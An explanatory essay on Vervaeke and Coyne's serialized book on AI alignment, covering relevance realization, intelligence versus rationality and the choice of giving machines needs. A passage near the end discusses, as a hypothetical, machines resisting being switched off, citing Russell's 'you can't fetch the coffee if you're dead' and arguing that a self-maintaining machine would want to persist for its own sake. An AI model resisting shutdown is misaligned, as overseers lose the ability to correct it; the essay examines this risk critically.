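# Mentoring the Machines: John Vervaeke and Shawn Coyne on aligning AI by cultivating wisdom

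## The book, its authors and how it was received

*Mentoring the Machines* is a book about artificial intelligence by John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, and Shawn Coyne, an editor who founded the publishing company Story Grid. Story Grid began publishing it in parts in the summer of 2023. The book addresses the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act in keeping with human values and welfare. Vervaeke and Coyne think that building the right rules and values into machines will fail once the machines become capable enough. They want people instead to raise such machines roughly as parents raise children, until the machines themselves care about what is true and good.

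OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 prompted the book. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to predict what comes next in a piece of text. By repeating that step, it can answer questions, write essays or produce computer code.

Three older terms help to classify such a machine. Weak AI performs a task that would take intelligence in a person, but it need not have a mind. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* defines AGI as broad human-level capability across tasks. Strong AI, a term that goes back to the philosopher John Searle, would be conscious or have a true mind. People often treat AGI and strong AI as the same thing, but Vervaeke's argument depends on the distinction. In April 2023 he thought GPT-4 was neither. He thought it wasn't general because it did brilliantly at some tasks and poorly at others, whereas a person's result on one task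 is a good guide to their results on the rest. He also thought that nothing mattered to it. The first objection concerned GPT-4 and could stop applying as models improve, but in Vervaeke's view the second would still apply however well they performed.

### From a video essay to a book

Vervaeke took his doctorate in philosophy at Toronto in 1997 and, according to his curriculum vitae, had already taught there for three years. Outside the university he is best known for *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a YouTube lecture series on why so many people in secular societies no longer know where to look for meaning or wisdom. In October 2018, well before ChatGPT, he gave a talk at the university's Centre for Ethics on why creating AI would require people to cultivate wisdom. He later said he had predicted in that talk that making a machine intelligent would not make it rational, and that GPT-4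 had since shown this.

On 16 April 2023, in *John Vervaeke Live Q and A*, a monthly session for his supporters, Vervaeke said he had spent three weeks preparing a response to GPT-4 and hoped to record it the next day. He had tried out the ideas on many people, including the technology entrepreneur Jordan Hall, with whom he had walked around Toronto for six or seven hours. He planned to cover the scientific, philosophical and spiritual significance of the new machines. Vervaeke expects that as machines take over more of what people call intelligence, people will look for their humanity elsewhere, in their bodies and in their capacity to grow beyond themselves.

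The video essay was online within a week. Its podcast version, *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take*, followed on 9 May and lasts an hour and 49 minutes. Vervaeke begins with an overview, covers the science and then the philosophy, and ends by warning that humanity faces a *kairos* (Greek for a decisive moment), possibly the greatest yet. Two colleagues from the Vervaeke Foundation, Ryan Barton and Eric Foster, join him.

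Most of the argument was already in the Q&A, though steps 5 and 6 below and the comparison with children come from later interviews. (1) GPT-4 is powerful, but much of its power comes from people, who have already sorted what matters from what does not in the text it learned from and in the feedback that shaped it. (2) Intelligence does not bring rationality with it, so a highly intelligent machine can still be full of falsehood and self-deception. (3) To be rational, a mind has to care about the truth. (4) Only a being with needs of its own can care about anything, and it has such needs because it must constantly make and maintain itself, as living things do. (5) People could build machines of that kind, but they do not have to. (6) Rules and values programmed into a very capable machine will not hold, because a system that organizes itself may develop beyond its programmers' control. (7)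 A machine that cared about the truth would be humble, because it would see how small its intelligence is compared with reality. (8) The way to align such machines is therefore to bring them up to hold standards as their own, as parents try to do with children. (9) Machines that turned out well could be wiser than people and could help people become wise, and then it would not matter if they surpassed us.

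Claims 3 and 4 are positions in the philosophy of mind, and better test scores would not settle them. Claim 6 is a forecast about engineering. Claim 7 is probably the most important, since Vervaeke makes humility before the truth the basis for a machine being moral at all. He told his supporters that "we should trust the fact that the truth is still the truth", which is closer to an appeal for trust than to a proof. The claim needs more support, because plenty of people who care about the truth are neither humble nor kind.

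Coyne saw the essay and got in touch almost at once. They already knew each other because Story Grid was turning *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis* into a book. Coyne had worked in publishing since 1991 and had a part in 374 books, according to the notes to *Why ChatGPT Can't Tell Compelling Stories (Yet)*, an episode of the physicist Brian Keating's podcast. Coyne thought the essay was important but too academic for most of the people it concerned, and he offered to make it accessible without oversimplifying it. Vervaeke had heard such offers before and had not liked the results, but he changed his mind when he read Coyne's manuscript of the first part.

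Vervaeke and Coyne told Keating in early 2024 that Coyne was responsible for most of the narrative, metaphors and analogies, while Vervaeke kept track of the argument and its scientific merit. Coyne also came up with the title. He dropped earlier candidates about war in favour of the comparison with parents and children that he had found in Vervaeke's talks. He also planned to build a theory of narrative, which he calls simulation synthesis theory, on two theories from Vervaeke's side: relevance realization (Vervaeke's account of how a mind picks out what matters to it) and predictive processing (the theory that minds work by constantly predicting their input and correcting the errors).

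### Which parts exist

Coyne planned the book as a serial, on the model of Charles Dickens's novels and Stephen King's *The Green Mile*. AI was moving quickly, and separate instalments would let each part take in recent events. In the video in which the authors announced the book, he gave this schedule:

| Part | Planned for | Planned subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *Orientation* | 1 August 2023 | How to think about AI in the first place |
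| 2. *Origins* | 5 September 2023 | Where the wish to build thinking machines comes from |
| 3. *Thresholds* | October 2023 | The steps by which machines could reach consciousness, rationality and wisdom |
| 4. *Alignment* | November 2023 | What the authors recommend |

A collected paperback and a signed hardcover were to follow in December, with a quarter of all proceeds going to the Vervaeke Foundation.

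The first two parts, *Orientation* and *Origins*, have come out. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln lists *Orientation* as a 114-page paperback dated 30 July 2023. *Origins* has 120 pages. In its description of *Origins*, the publisher presents AI as the latest in a line of broken codes: the energy code of the atom in 1945, the information code of DNA in 1953, and then the human mind, which a small group of researchers set out to crack in the summer of 1956.

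The other two parts, *Thresholds* and *Alignment*, do not appear to be on sale, and there is no sign of the collected edition, though booksellers on AbeBooks still offer *Orientation* as "Book 1 of 4". When Vervaeke and Coyne spoke to Keating, Coyne was still working on *Thresholds*, several months after its planned date, and was using ChatGPT to check some of his claims. Open Library lists *Thresholds* with two ISBNs and the year 2023, but that record was created on 18 July 2023, before Part One was out, so it shows only that Story Grid had announced the title.

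In October 2024 Story Grid published the 424-page first volume of *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, written by Christopher Mastropietro and Vervaeke and edited by Coyne. In May 2025 Vervaeke released *What AI Can Never Be*, a lecture about the differences between intelligence, rationality, reasonableness and wisdom.

The published parts introduce the subject and tell the history. The two parts that seem to be missing were to explain how a machine could come to care and what people should then do, which makes the argument harder to assess. The best sources for those steps are Vervaeke's talks and interviews, where he speaks without a script and often says that a fuller argument exists elsewhere.

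### Why the authors write for the commons

Vervaeke and Coyne say they write for "the commons", the part of social life that nobody owns and that runs on civility and informal agreement. Coyne gives the examples of neighbours keeping an eye on each other's children and helping each other out when it snows. He took the idea of the commons from a conversation between Vervaeke and Hall about governance. In this view, the state makes sure that everyone follows the same rules, the market lets people trade fairly, and both depend on the commons. Coyne thinks that over the past 70 years or so the state and the market have merged and people have lost sight of the commons.

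Vervaeke believes that the forces now driving AI reward behaviour that is bad for humanity, and that humanity could destroy itself if they go unchecked. In its description of *Orientation*, the publisher says more crudely that technology leaders are gambling with everyone's future and that governments would use "totalitarian strategies" against a problem they do not understand. If a capable machine is something like a young person, then companies and ministries are also the wrong institutions to raise it. Coyne compares its arrival to that of a new neighbour, whom people welcome and show how things are done.

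This is appealing, but companies train the large models on computers they own or rent, and a fellowship of concerned citizens has no obvious way to take part. It could press for different laws or for different conduct by the companies, but then it would be working through the state and the market after all. Perhaps *Alignment* was meant to address this problem, but the announcement goes no further than a call to action.

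Vervaeke and Coyne also disagree with the two loudest camps in the debate. As Coyne describes them, one camp expects the machines to destroy everything and wants the state to stop them, while the other is rushing in because it expects to get rich. He calls both foolish. Vervaeke objects to their method. He told Keating that forecasters on both sides tend to extend a graph of a single variable exponentially, which people are bad at doing. He prefers to speak of thresholds, points at which people will have to choose whether to give machines some new capacity.

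Vervaeke and Coyne still think the stakes are very high. Coyne thinks AI is probably a bigger event than the atomic bomb. Vervaeke agrees, and compares it to the collapse of civilization at the end of the Bronze Age. They reject the pessimists' sense that the outcome is already fixed, and their remedy of handing the problem to the state.

### Reception

Most of the attention came from podcasts. Besides Keating, Meghan Daum interviewed the authors on The Unspeakable Podcast in early 2024, and asked among other things how worried people should be about computers destroying civilization. Vervaeke went through the essay's argument with Jonathan Pageau and D. C. Schindler in *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, a discussion on Ken Lowry's channel.

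Such conversations are usually friendly, but Keating pressed on some weak points. He asked whether a machine could learn as people do if it felt no pain, and how anyone could mentor a conscious machine without a definition of consciousness. Vervaeke replied that sciences tend to arrive at their definitions late. He would start with what consciousness does, and hoped this would eventually support plausible judgements about which machines have it. He did not claim that this research programme had already produced results.

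The writer Bill Benzon posted a mixed response to the video essay in April 2023, before finishing it. The presentation irritated Benzon, especially the video's title, which billed Vervaeke as internationally acclaimed. Benzon also thought there was too much talk of emergence and autopoiesis (the self-making of living things), terms Benzon tends to regard as stand-ins for things nobody understands yet. This is a fair worry about claim 4, which rests on autopoiesis. But Benzon found the distinction between intelligence and rationality interesting, and credited Vervaeke with seeing both the power of the technology and the challenge it poses to people's sense of who they are. Benzon was unsure what to think of the essay's turn to theology.

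On Goodreads, *Orientation* has only 19 ratings, 15 of them four or five stars, and four written reviews. Some of this enthusiasm was for the authors more than for the text, as one reviewer, writing before the publication date, mainly looked forward to the rest. The longest and most searching review, posted by Elena in December 2023, agrees that market forces should not guide how AI is taught and praises the book's return to basic questions about intelligence and wisdom. But Elena doubts that people can extend their compassion to machines, and asks whether a world in which many children lack a basic education has the resources to mentor them. Companies already spend heavily on training AI, so a shortage of money is not a decisive objection. Her objection is stronger if it concerns care, because the authors are asking people for care and people have a limited amount to give.

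Other discussion is scattered among people who already followed Vervaeke's work or had come across one of his talks. An admirer started a thread about his talk *The principles of intelligence and cognition* on the forum of the AI company Numenta, but the replies soon turned to media hype and whether language models learn concepts. A thread called *Ethics and AI* on the Second Renaissance forum covers related questions about empathy in machines. LessWrong, where much of the debate about alignment takes place, has had a lecture club on *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, but it discussed those lectures rather than the book. No review of *Mentoring the Machines* has been found in the press, in an academic journal or on an alignment forum. The researchers whose approach the book rejects do not seem to have replied to it.

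## Relevance realization and why intelligence is not rationality

In *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, Vervaeke uses windy weather to show that logic cannot determine which implications of a fact are relevant, because relevance changes with people's plans even when the implications stay the same. A forecast of wind has endless implications, such as boats heeling, washing drying faster and pollen travelling further. Someone about to go sailing thinks of a few of these, someone with a kite thinks of others, and someone who plans to stay in and watch films may think of none. Nobody considers them all, because even briefly checking whether each one matters would take longer than the day.

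The frame problem is how to find what matters without first examining everything that does not. John McCarthy and Pat Hayes raised a narrow version of it in 1969, for AI programs that reasoned in formal logic. Philosophers then widened it to cover any limited mind.

Early AI researchers tended to treat solving a problem as a search, in which a program looks for a path of permitted moves from a starting state to a goal. With ten possible moves at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 paths, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years. The philosopher Seager cites the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that could manage logic and chess puzzles but soon ran into this kind of growth in the number of paths.

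Most problems in life are harder still, because nobody has spelled out the goal or the moves. In *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, Vervaeke and Ferraro (2013) argue that solving them therefore depends largely on how a person frames them. One of their examples is a chessboard whose 64 squares can be covered exactly by 32 dominoes, each covering two squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Someone could try arrangements for a very long time without finding one that works or proving that none exists. Thinking about the colours shows at once that it is impossible, because every domino covers one black and one white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The solver could see the colours from the start and only had to realize that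 they were relevant.

### Trade-offs instead of a definition

Vervaeke thinks relevance can't be defined and then programmed into a machine. The things people find relevant have no property in common, any more than the things that happen on Tuesdays do, and what matters this minute may not matter the next. *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012) therefore tries to explain the process by which a mind keeps working out what is relevant, using Darwin's theory as a model. No trait makes an animal fit everywhere (a great white shark would die within minutes in the Sahara). Darwin explained fitness without a list of traits that define it, by showing how natural selection keeps producing it as conditions change.

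In a mind, the work of natural selection falls to pairs of processes that pull against each other. Vervaeke goes through three of them in *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a lecture based on the 2012 paper:

- **Compression against particularization.** Compression keeps what many cases share. A scientist who draws a straight line through ten scattered points may miss all ten, but can use the line to predict an eleventh. Particularization stays close to the details of the case at hand, like a curve that bends to pass through every point. A mind that only compresses overlooks exceptions, and one that only particularizes learns nothing it can use elsewhere.
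- **Exploiting against exploring.** An animal can go on feeding where it is or look for somewhere better. The longer it stays, the more it may be missing, but moving costs energy and the next place may be no better.
- **Focusing against diversifying.** A mind can put its effort into one goal or spread it over several as a hedge.

In each pair, one side favours efficiency and the other favours resilience, the capacity to cope with surprises. The balance between them has to keep shifting with the situation, so permanently favouring one side or settling on an average would not work. The nervous system similarly keeps raising and lowering a person's arousal.

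Timothy Lillicrap, a former student of Vervaeke's who became a prominent AI researcher, pointed out while they were writing the paper that people in machine learning already used several of these strategies. The theory therefore never treated brains and machines as wholly different, which is relevant to what Vervaeke later said about GPT-4.

Vervaeke says that the three pairs are examples and that there are probably more. Leaving the list open makes the theory hard to test, since almost any flexible behaviour can be described afterwards as a balance between some pair of opposites. He also claims that relevance realization is general intelligence, because intelligence tests reward people for finding patterns, judging similarities and coping with ill-defined problems, which are the tasks where he thinks relevance realization is needed. This overlap makes a connection plausible, but it doesn't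 show that a single process is at work, because several mechanisms could produce the same abilities.

In a 2022 paper, Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and Vervaeke connect the theory to predictive processing. When the mind corrects a prediction, the size of the correction depends on precision, which is how much the mind trusts a signal. In the simplest version, the mind moves its estimate towards the new evidence by a fraction of the error. That fraction is the precision of the evidence divided by the combined precision of the evidence and the prediction. Suppose someone expects a wind of 20 km/h but judges from the trees that it is 40. If they trust both equally, they settle on 30. If they trust their eyes four times as much as their expectation, they settle on 36. In practice, the mind ignores a signal with almost no precision.

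According to the host of *Exploring the Mind*, a podcast that interviewed Vervaeke, the 2022 paper puts trade-offs in setting these weights at the heart of people's ability to ignore things intelligently. This is more exact than the talk of opposites, and it suggests what one might measure in a brain. But something still has to set the weights, and setting them well seems to require knowing what is relevant. *What active inference still can't do* (2025), a critique of the branch of predictive processing that also covers action, concludes that no approach in cognitive science, including this one, has yet solved the problem of relevance. I think that is the safer view. Relevance realization describes well what a solution would have to do and offers some likely parts of one.

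### How a mind comes to fool itself

The most important link between relevance realization and *Mentoring the Machines* is the claim that whatever makes a mind adaptive also makes it prone to self-deception. A mind copes with the world by ignoring most of it, and it doesn't have the resources to check everything it ignores. So it will sometimes ignore something it needed without noticing that anything is missing. It can't fix this by no longer ignoring things, because then it couldn't think at all.

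So far, this shows only that every limited mind makes mistakes it does not notice. In self-deception, the mind also sustains the mistake. To explain how, Vervaeke and Ferraro use an idea from the psychologist David Perkins. The brain constantly reorganizes itself, without anyone deciding that it should, through self-reinforcing loops of activity. This is usually useful, but a loop can settle into a destructive pattern. A person with depression, for instance, may explain events in a way that makes everything look hopeless, then notice and remember whatever fits that explanation, which makes it more convincing. Vervaeke and Ferraro call such patterns parasitic because they use the same processes that normally make people adaptable. More facts do not help much, because the person will interpret them in the same way.

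Rationality, in their account, is what people learn to deal with this. It means using intelligence to monitor how one reaches conclusions and to step in when something is going wrong. They think it takes at least two habits. The first is active open-mindedness, the psychologist Jonathan Baron's term for deliberately looking for bias in one's own reasoning. The second is mindfulness, which here means paying attention to how one is framing a situation and practicing shifting the frame. Wisdom is the use of rationality to improve rationality itself.

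This also explains why Vervaeke distinguishes four kinds of knowing. Propositional knowing is knowing that something is the case, such as that cats are mammals. Procedural knowing is knowing how to do something, such as swim. Perspectival knowing is knowing what it is like to be in a situation, including what stands out and what fades into the background. Participatory knowing comes from being a certain kind of agent in a setting that fits, as a teacher knows a classroom by being a teacher in it. (In 2013 Vervaeke and Ferraro listed only the first three.) Vervaeke places relevance realization below the level of propositions. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Harold Brown about the rule "be kind". Kindness to one's child differs from kindness to a friend or a stranger. One could write further rules to cover these differences, but those would need rules for applying them, and so on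 without end, so at some point a skill of judgement has to take over.

This is a good argument against a machine that runs on written rules. It has less force against a language model, which learns how people speak to children and to strangers from a vast number of examples, without being given rules for the difference. That leaves open whether the model has its own judgement or a copy of other people's, and Vervaeke's verdict on GPT-4 depends on the answer.

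### How far intelligence predicts rationality

If rationality is a separate, learned skill, then intelligent people should often lack it. Vervaeke and Ferraro rely on the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who has spent much of his career working on tests of rational thinking, often with Richard West and Maggie Toplak. Many of these tests measure whether people use a shortcut when they should work something out, for instance by judging an event likely because it is easy to remember. Vervaeke and Ferraro report that Stanovich has good evidence that intelligence is "largely not predictive" of the ability to behave rationally.

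People sometimes quantify this by saying that intelligence explains about 30% of the variance in rationality, meaning the differences between people's scores. This is a much stronger relation than it may sound. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9%, and explaining 30% takes a correlation of about 0.55. People can easily mistake "a correlation of 0.3" for "30%", and "largely not predictive" fits 9% far better.

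The figure also depends on the test. A handful of trick questions gives an unreliable measure, which weakens its correlation with other tests. The usual formula estimates the observed correlation by multiplying the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Suppose, using numbers I made up for illustration, that the true correlation is 0.55, the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, and a short test of biases has a reliability of 0.35. The observed correlation would then be about 0.31. So 9% and 30% could both describe the same people, and anyone who quotes either figure should say which tests it came from.

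Either number is consistent with Vervaeke's argument, which needs only the claim that intelligence is not enough for rationality. Even with a correlation of 0.55, many intelligent people reason badly. A more serious limitation is that all of this evidence concerns people. It gives some reason to expect that intelligence and rationality could diverge in a machine as well, but doesn't indicate by how much.

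### The verdict on GPT-4

In April 2023, one of Vervaeke's supporters asked him whether GPT-4 was doing relevance realization. He said the answer was complicated and gave reasons on both sides.

Vervaeke thought that deep learning already did part of relevance realization. Deep networks both compress and particularize, which he compared to selection and variation in evolution, and GPT-4 did so on an enormous scale. As a language model, it also predicted its input, so it did some predictive processing. He took its success as support for his theory, since engineers had got powerful results by mechanizing parts of the process he described.

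The argument for "no" was that GPT-4 relied on people's judgements of relevance. People selected its texts and rated its answers, and language itself reflects such judgements, because how people combine words depends on what they think matters. Vervaeke concluded that GPT-4 was largely imitating relevance realization and did not explain how intelligence works, since a chimpanzee is intelligent without any texts to learn from. The next section covers his deeper objection, that things can be relevant only to a being with needs.

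The point about the chimpanzee seems right to me. Intelligence came before writing, so a theory that starts from a mass of text leaves out how intelligence began. But this is a much weaker objection to calling GPT-4 intelligent than to using it to explain intelligence. Children also learn what matters largely from adults, through language, books chosen for them and frequent correction, and nobody concludes that their judgement is fake. Vervaeke would have to show that a sense of relevance learned from others fails where one developed independently does not, perhaps in situations unlike anything in the training data. People can test this, and the answer may change from one model to the next.

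He was also rather quick to count GPT-4 in his favour. He took its successes as support for his account of intelligence, and its falsehoods as support for his claim that intelligence does not bring rationality. Both readings are reasonable, but if either result would support his theory, GPT-4 was not much of a test of it. It also isn't clear that GPT-4 made things up for the same reason people deceive themselves. A system trained to produce plausible text may produce plausible falsehoods without the kind of self-reinforcing loop Perkins had in mind.

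At the time Vervaeke saw no lasting barrier to genuine AI. The next year he and four others published a paper that seems less hopeful. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, but nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant in an open world. If another algorithm is used to choose what to consider, it needs limits of its own, which leads to a regress. The paper extends this argument to machine learning, on the grounds that programmers still supply the frame, if only indirectly.

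Vervaeke and Coyne allow that a program can mimic relevance realization, which is a larger concession than it looks. Their argument, if it works, rules out a complete formal theory of relevance, but organisms also get by with a solution that is incomplete and good enough. The argument sets no limit on how good a program's imitation could become, and we would want to know that limit to judge what machines will be able to do.

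### Do language models have general ability?

Vervaeke's complaint that GPT-4 was too uneven to be generally intelligent draws on a finding by the psychologist Charles Spearman. Early in the twentieth century, Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Researchers have confirmed the pattern many times and call whatever lies behind it the general factor. GPT-4's exam results would have put it in the top tenth of applicants to Harvard, yet Vervaeke and a colleague found its summary of one of his talks generic and about as good as a middling high-school student's work.

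The example is outdated as evidence about AI today, because language models have become much stronger since then. Vervaeke said that his point, which was about the unevenness, did not depend on that summary.

However, Spearman's finding is about differences between people, and Vervaeke was describing the strengths and weaknesses of one machine. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a law exam and 50, 40 and 30 on writing summaries. Each is far worse at summaries than at law, but the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so anyone who knows a model's law score can work out its summary score. Repeating Spearman's test requires comparing many models, which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 tests. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others, and a general factor emerged, much as it does in people.

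So the claim is wrong if it means that models' scores on different tests do not predict one another. But this does not show that models have the same kind of general factor as people. Models differ greatly in size and in the computing power used to train them, and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so the general factor among them may mostly reflect scale. Many are also adapted from the same few originals, so the 591 models are not independent in the way 591 unrelated people would be. Part of Vervaeke's observation still holds, because a model's abilities can look very uneven next to a person's. A user who sees a model do brilliantly at one task may trust it too much with another that a similarly brilliant person would find easy.

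### Relevance realization as a method

Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and many questions depend on details scattered across far more. In September 2026, a group at the University of Washington applied Vervaeke's theory to this problem. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, R3Con, which incorporates two principles from his work: what is relevant depends on the task, and it changes as one learns more.

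They illustrate it with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The question is how many people Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were. R3Con works in three phases:

1. The model reads each document and summarizes what it contributes to the question. Then it does so again, this time with the summaries of all the other documents in view. It does not see its own earlier summary of the document, which might be incomplete and mislead it. In the first round, a newspaper report yields only an unnamed corpse tied to a ship's wheel. In the second, the model also knows from the ship's log that the captain planned to tie his hands to the wheel, and it can name the victim.
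2. The model chooses a structure that suits the question. Here it is a record of deaths, grouped into those at sea and those in England, with names, causes and evidence. It goes back to the original documents to fill this in.
3. A model that can write and run code explores the result and answers the question.

R3Con found all 13 victims. The nine rival methods all failed on the deaths at sea. One of them, which keeps a running memory as it processes the text, no longer had the sailors in its memory when it reached the evidence that Dracula was on board.

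R3Con also beat the best rival by almost 20 percentage points on CorpusQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on hundreds of documents, and by just over 8 on a second benchmark, Loong. Even with smaller models, of 9 billion parameters on CorpusQA and 4 billion on Loong, it beat every rival that used a 35-billion-parameter model. With the 35-billion model, it did better on CorpusQA than Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, at a bit more than a quarter of the cost.

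This is decent evidence that the two principles are useful, but weaker evidence for the theory behind them. The design makes no visible use of the opposed processes at the centre of the 2012 paper, and an engineer could have thought of reading everything twice without cognitive science. Still, an ordinary program reassessed what was relevant as it read, which is a good part of what Vervaeke means by relevance realization, though it was working on a question someone else had asked.

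## What it would take for a machine to care

R3Con worked on someone else's question and had nothing to lose by getting the answer wrong. Vervaeke thinks a machine with something to lose would be a very different kind of thing, and that people could build one only through a series of choices. He calls these choices thresholds, and people can decline to cross each one.

### Choices instead of forecasts

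Vervaeke preferred thresholds because he distrusted the single-variable graphs that circulated after GPT-4 came out, since progress in AI depends on many things at once. He thought it ridiculous to forecast either utopia or human extinction within a year. He also expected diminishing returns to set in, though he said nobody knew where.

He was right about the extreme forecasts, but his complaint now looks like a weak reason to ignore trend lines. AI has kept improving very quickly, and extending the curve in 2023 would have given a more accurate forecast than expecting it to flatten soon.

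A better argument for thresholds is that a graph of capability can't be used to predict whether anyone will pay to build a machine with a body and needs, because that depends on what people want. But Vervaeke does predict that machines that don't care about the truth will make expensive mistakes, and that investors will respond by demanding machines that correct themselves. If he is right about those incentives, "we" will hardly make the choice together, because one company will go ahead and its competitors will follow.

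### Whether to make machines self-correcting

The first choice is whether to make machines rational as well as intelligent. A rational machine, as Vervaeke means it, looks for its own self-deception, not just errors in its output, because it cares about the truth and doesn't want to lose track of what it is doing. He thinks this takes some capacity to reflect, something like working memory and perhaps something like consciousness.

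A limited mind can't check for every error, just as it can't think about everything, so it has to sense which possible errors matter. In Vervaeke's view only a mind that cares can do this, and a machine that cares raises ethical questions as well as economic ones, presumably because people could wrong it. If people refuse to build machines that care, machines will go on becoming more powerful without getting better at noticing their own errors. Such machines might do great harm without hostility, because they are indifferent to everything.

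### Whether to give them bodies and needs

Vervaeke's argument for the second threshold has three steps:

1. Information is relevant only to something that has goals or needs.
2. Only a being that must keep making and maintaining itself has needs of its own.
3. Caring about the truth develops out of this more basic caring, so only such a being can care about the truth.

Vervaeke illustrates this with a fire, a thermostat, a paramecium and a person. A fire organizes itself, drawing in air and keeping a rough shape, but it does not look for wood. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but someone else chose that temperature, and the thermostat is unharmed if the room drops to 5. Vervaeke says it differs from an agent because it cannot detect the consequences of its own behaviour and adjust to them. That seems slightly wrong, since the thermostat does switch off the heating when the room gets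 warm, but it has no stake in the result.

A paramecium, a single-celled organism, does have a stake. It swims towards food and away from poison, and it dies if it gets this wrong too often. It is also autopoietic, meaning it continually makes itself. As Jaeger and colleagues describe it, a cell's metabolism produces proteins and other large molecules. These fold into working shapes only under the right internal conditions, which the cell maintains by controlling what crosses its membrane. The membrane is built from the cell's own products. Each process needs the others, and if they stop, the cell dies. Jaeger and colleagues argue that the difference between good and bad begins here, because some things keep the cell going and others do not.

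A person has the same kind of stake and also a sense of self. Vervaeke thinks evolution put the old capacity for caring to a new use, as it did when it adapted the tongue for speech. Keating asked whether a machine could have what Einstein called his happiest thought, that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Vervaeke replied that Einstein's happiness went beyond pleasure. Einstein could judge that the thought was true and beautiful and that it would be good for others to think it, and this mattered to the kind of life he was trying to live.

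The third step is the weakest. What helps a creature survive often coincides with what is true, but not always, and needs are one of the main reasons people deceive themselves. A man who needs to believe his business is sound has a motive to misread the accounts that software without needs lacks. So even if needs are necessary for caring about the truth, they are not sufficient, and giving them to a machine could make its self-deception worse. The comparison with the tongue shows that evolution can reuse an old capacity, but it doesn't explain how a concern for food would become a concern for truth in a machine.

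The wider theory behind this is 4E cognitive science, which holds that thinking is embodied, embedded, extended and enacted. Thinking depends on a creature's body and surroundings, can include tools such as a notebook, and happens through action, as when someone turns an object over to see what it is. Jaeger and colleagues compare a paramecium with a porpoise. Both live in water, but water is like syrup to something as small as a paramecium, which has to drill its way through. The porpoise barely notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body instead. What is relevant about water therefore depends partly on the organism.

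Michael Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* applies this to the alignment problem. Cannon says most researchers try to specify the right goal, or a way for the machine to learn it. Cannon proposes making AI more like humans in the four respects above, so that it comes to see the same problems as people do. Cannon acknowledges that this has a drawback, because much of AI's value lies in finding solutions that people would not.

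Bodies would also be expensive, and Vervaeke says that putting these machines into robots would make the alignment problem worse by orders of magnitude. Giving machines needs may be even more dangerous. Cannon quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off. Russell's machine protects itself only so that it can fetch the coffee, and he hopes to remove that motive by making machines unsure of what people want, so that they defer to people. A self-maintaining machine would want to go on existing for its own sake, and making it unsure of what people want would not change that.

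If people choose not to cross this threshold, their machines will have no such drive of their own. According to Vervaeke, those machines will never hold themselves to a standard, so people will have to rely on programming whose results may develop in ways nobody intended.

### Whether they must be many

Vervaeke also thinks that a rational machine could not be the only one of its kind. One reason he gives, without spelling it out, is the trade-off between bias and variance. A learner that is too simple misses real patterns (bias), and one that is too flexible sees patterns in noise (variance). A group can reduce the second problem. If *n* learners each have variance σ², and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

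σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Averaging the predictions of ten learners whose errors are independent reduces the variance to a tenth of a single learner's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, 91% of the variance remains, and averaging does not reduce any bias they all share. Thousands of copies of one model would therefore not make much of a society, so the machines would have to differ from one another.

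The other reason comes from Hegel. Someone who alone decides whether they have followed a standard can't tell following it from merely thinking they have. A standard binds them only if others can hold them to it, and if they recognize those others as entitled to do so and are recognized in return. Vervaeke concludes that rational machines would have to recognize one another in this way and therefore need a culture. He adds that philosophers such as Robert Brandom have explained Hegel's idea without appealing to anything supernatural.

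This is a good argument for outside criticism, which scientists rely on all the time, but it does not show that the critics must be machines. People could criticize a machine's work, at least while they can follow what it is doing. Beyond that point machines might need peers, but a group of machines could develop standards that people had no part in setting and might not like. Withholding peers is also risky, because a single very capable machine would be the only judge of its own work.

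### Whether anyone can assemble a living thing

The philosopher D. C. Schindler accepts the link between intelligence and life but doubts that people can manufacture either. He raised this doubt in *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a conversation with Vervaeke posted by the icon carver Jonathan Pageau. Schindler thinks that intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of behaving. A living thing has a unity that comes before its parts and relates them to one another, and it passes that unity on when it reproduces. A maker starts with the parts and assembles them, so it is hard to see where the unity would come from.

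Vervaeke answered that for most of history only living things could fly, yet an aeroplane really flies rather than simulating flight. Building aeroplanes also taught engineers that lift and propulsion, which birds and insects combine, can come from separate mechanisms. Schindler replied that making something that flies is different from making a bird, because there is something it is like for a bird to be alive. Vervaeke suspected that this assumed, without argument, that life has a special ingredient. He said that consciousness affects what people do, so one can't neatly separate being conscious from what consciousness does. He also pointed out that an organism is itself a society of billions of cells.

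Schindler and Vervaeke did not settle the question, but their views were closer than they sounded. Schindler was asking a question and did not claim to have proved anything impossible. He could imagine an artificial intelligence derived from a living thing by something like cloning, though the idea frightened him. Vervaeke has graduate students working on chemical systems that sustain their own reactions and solve problems.

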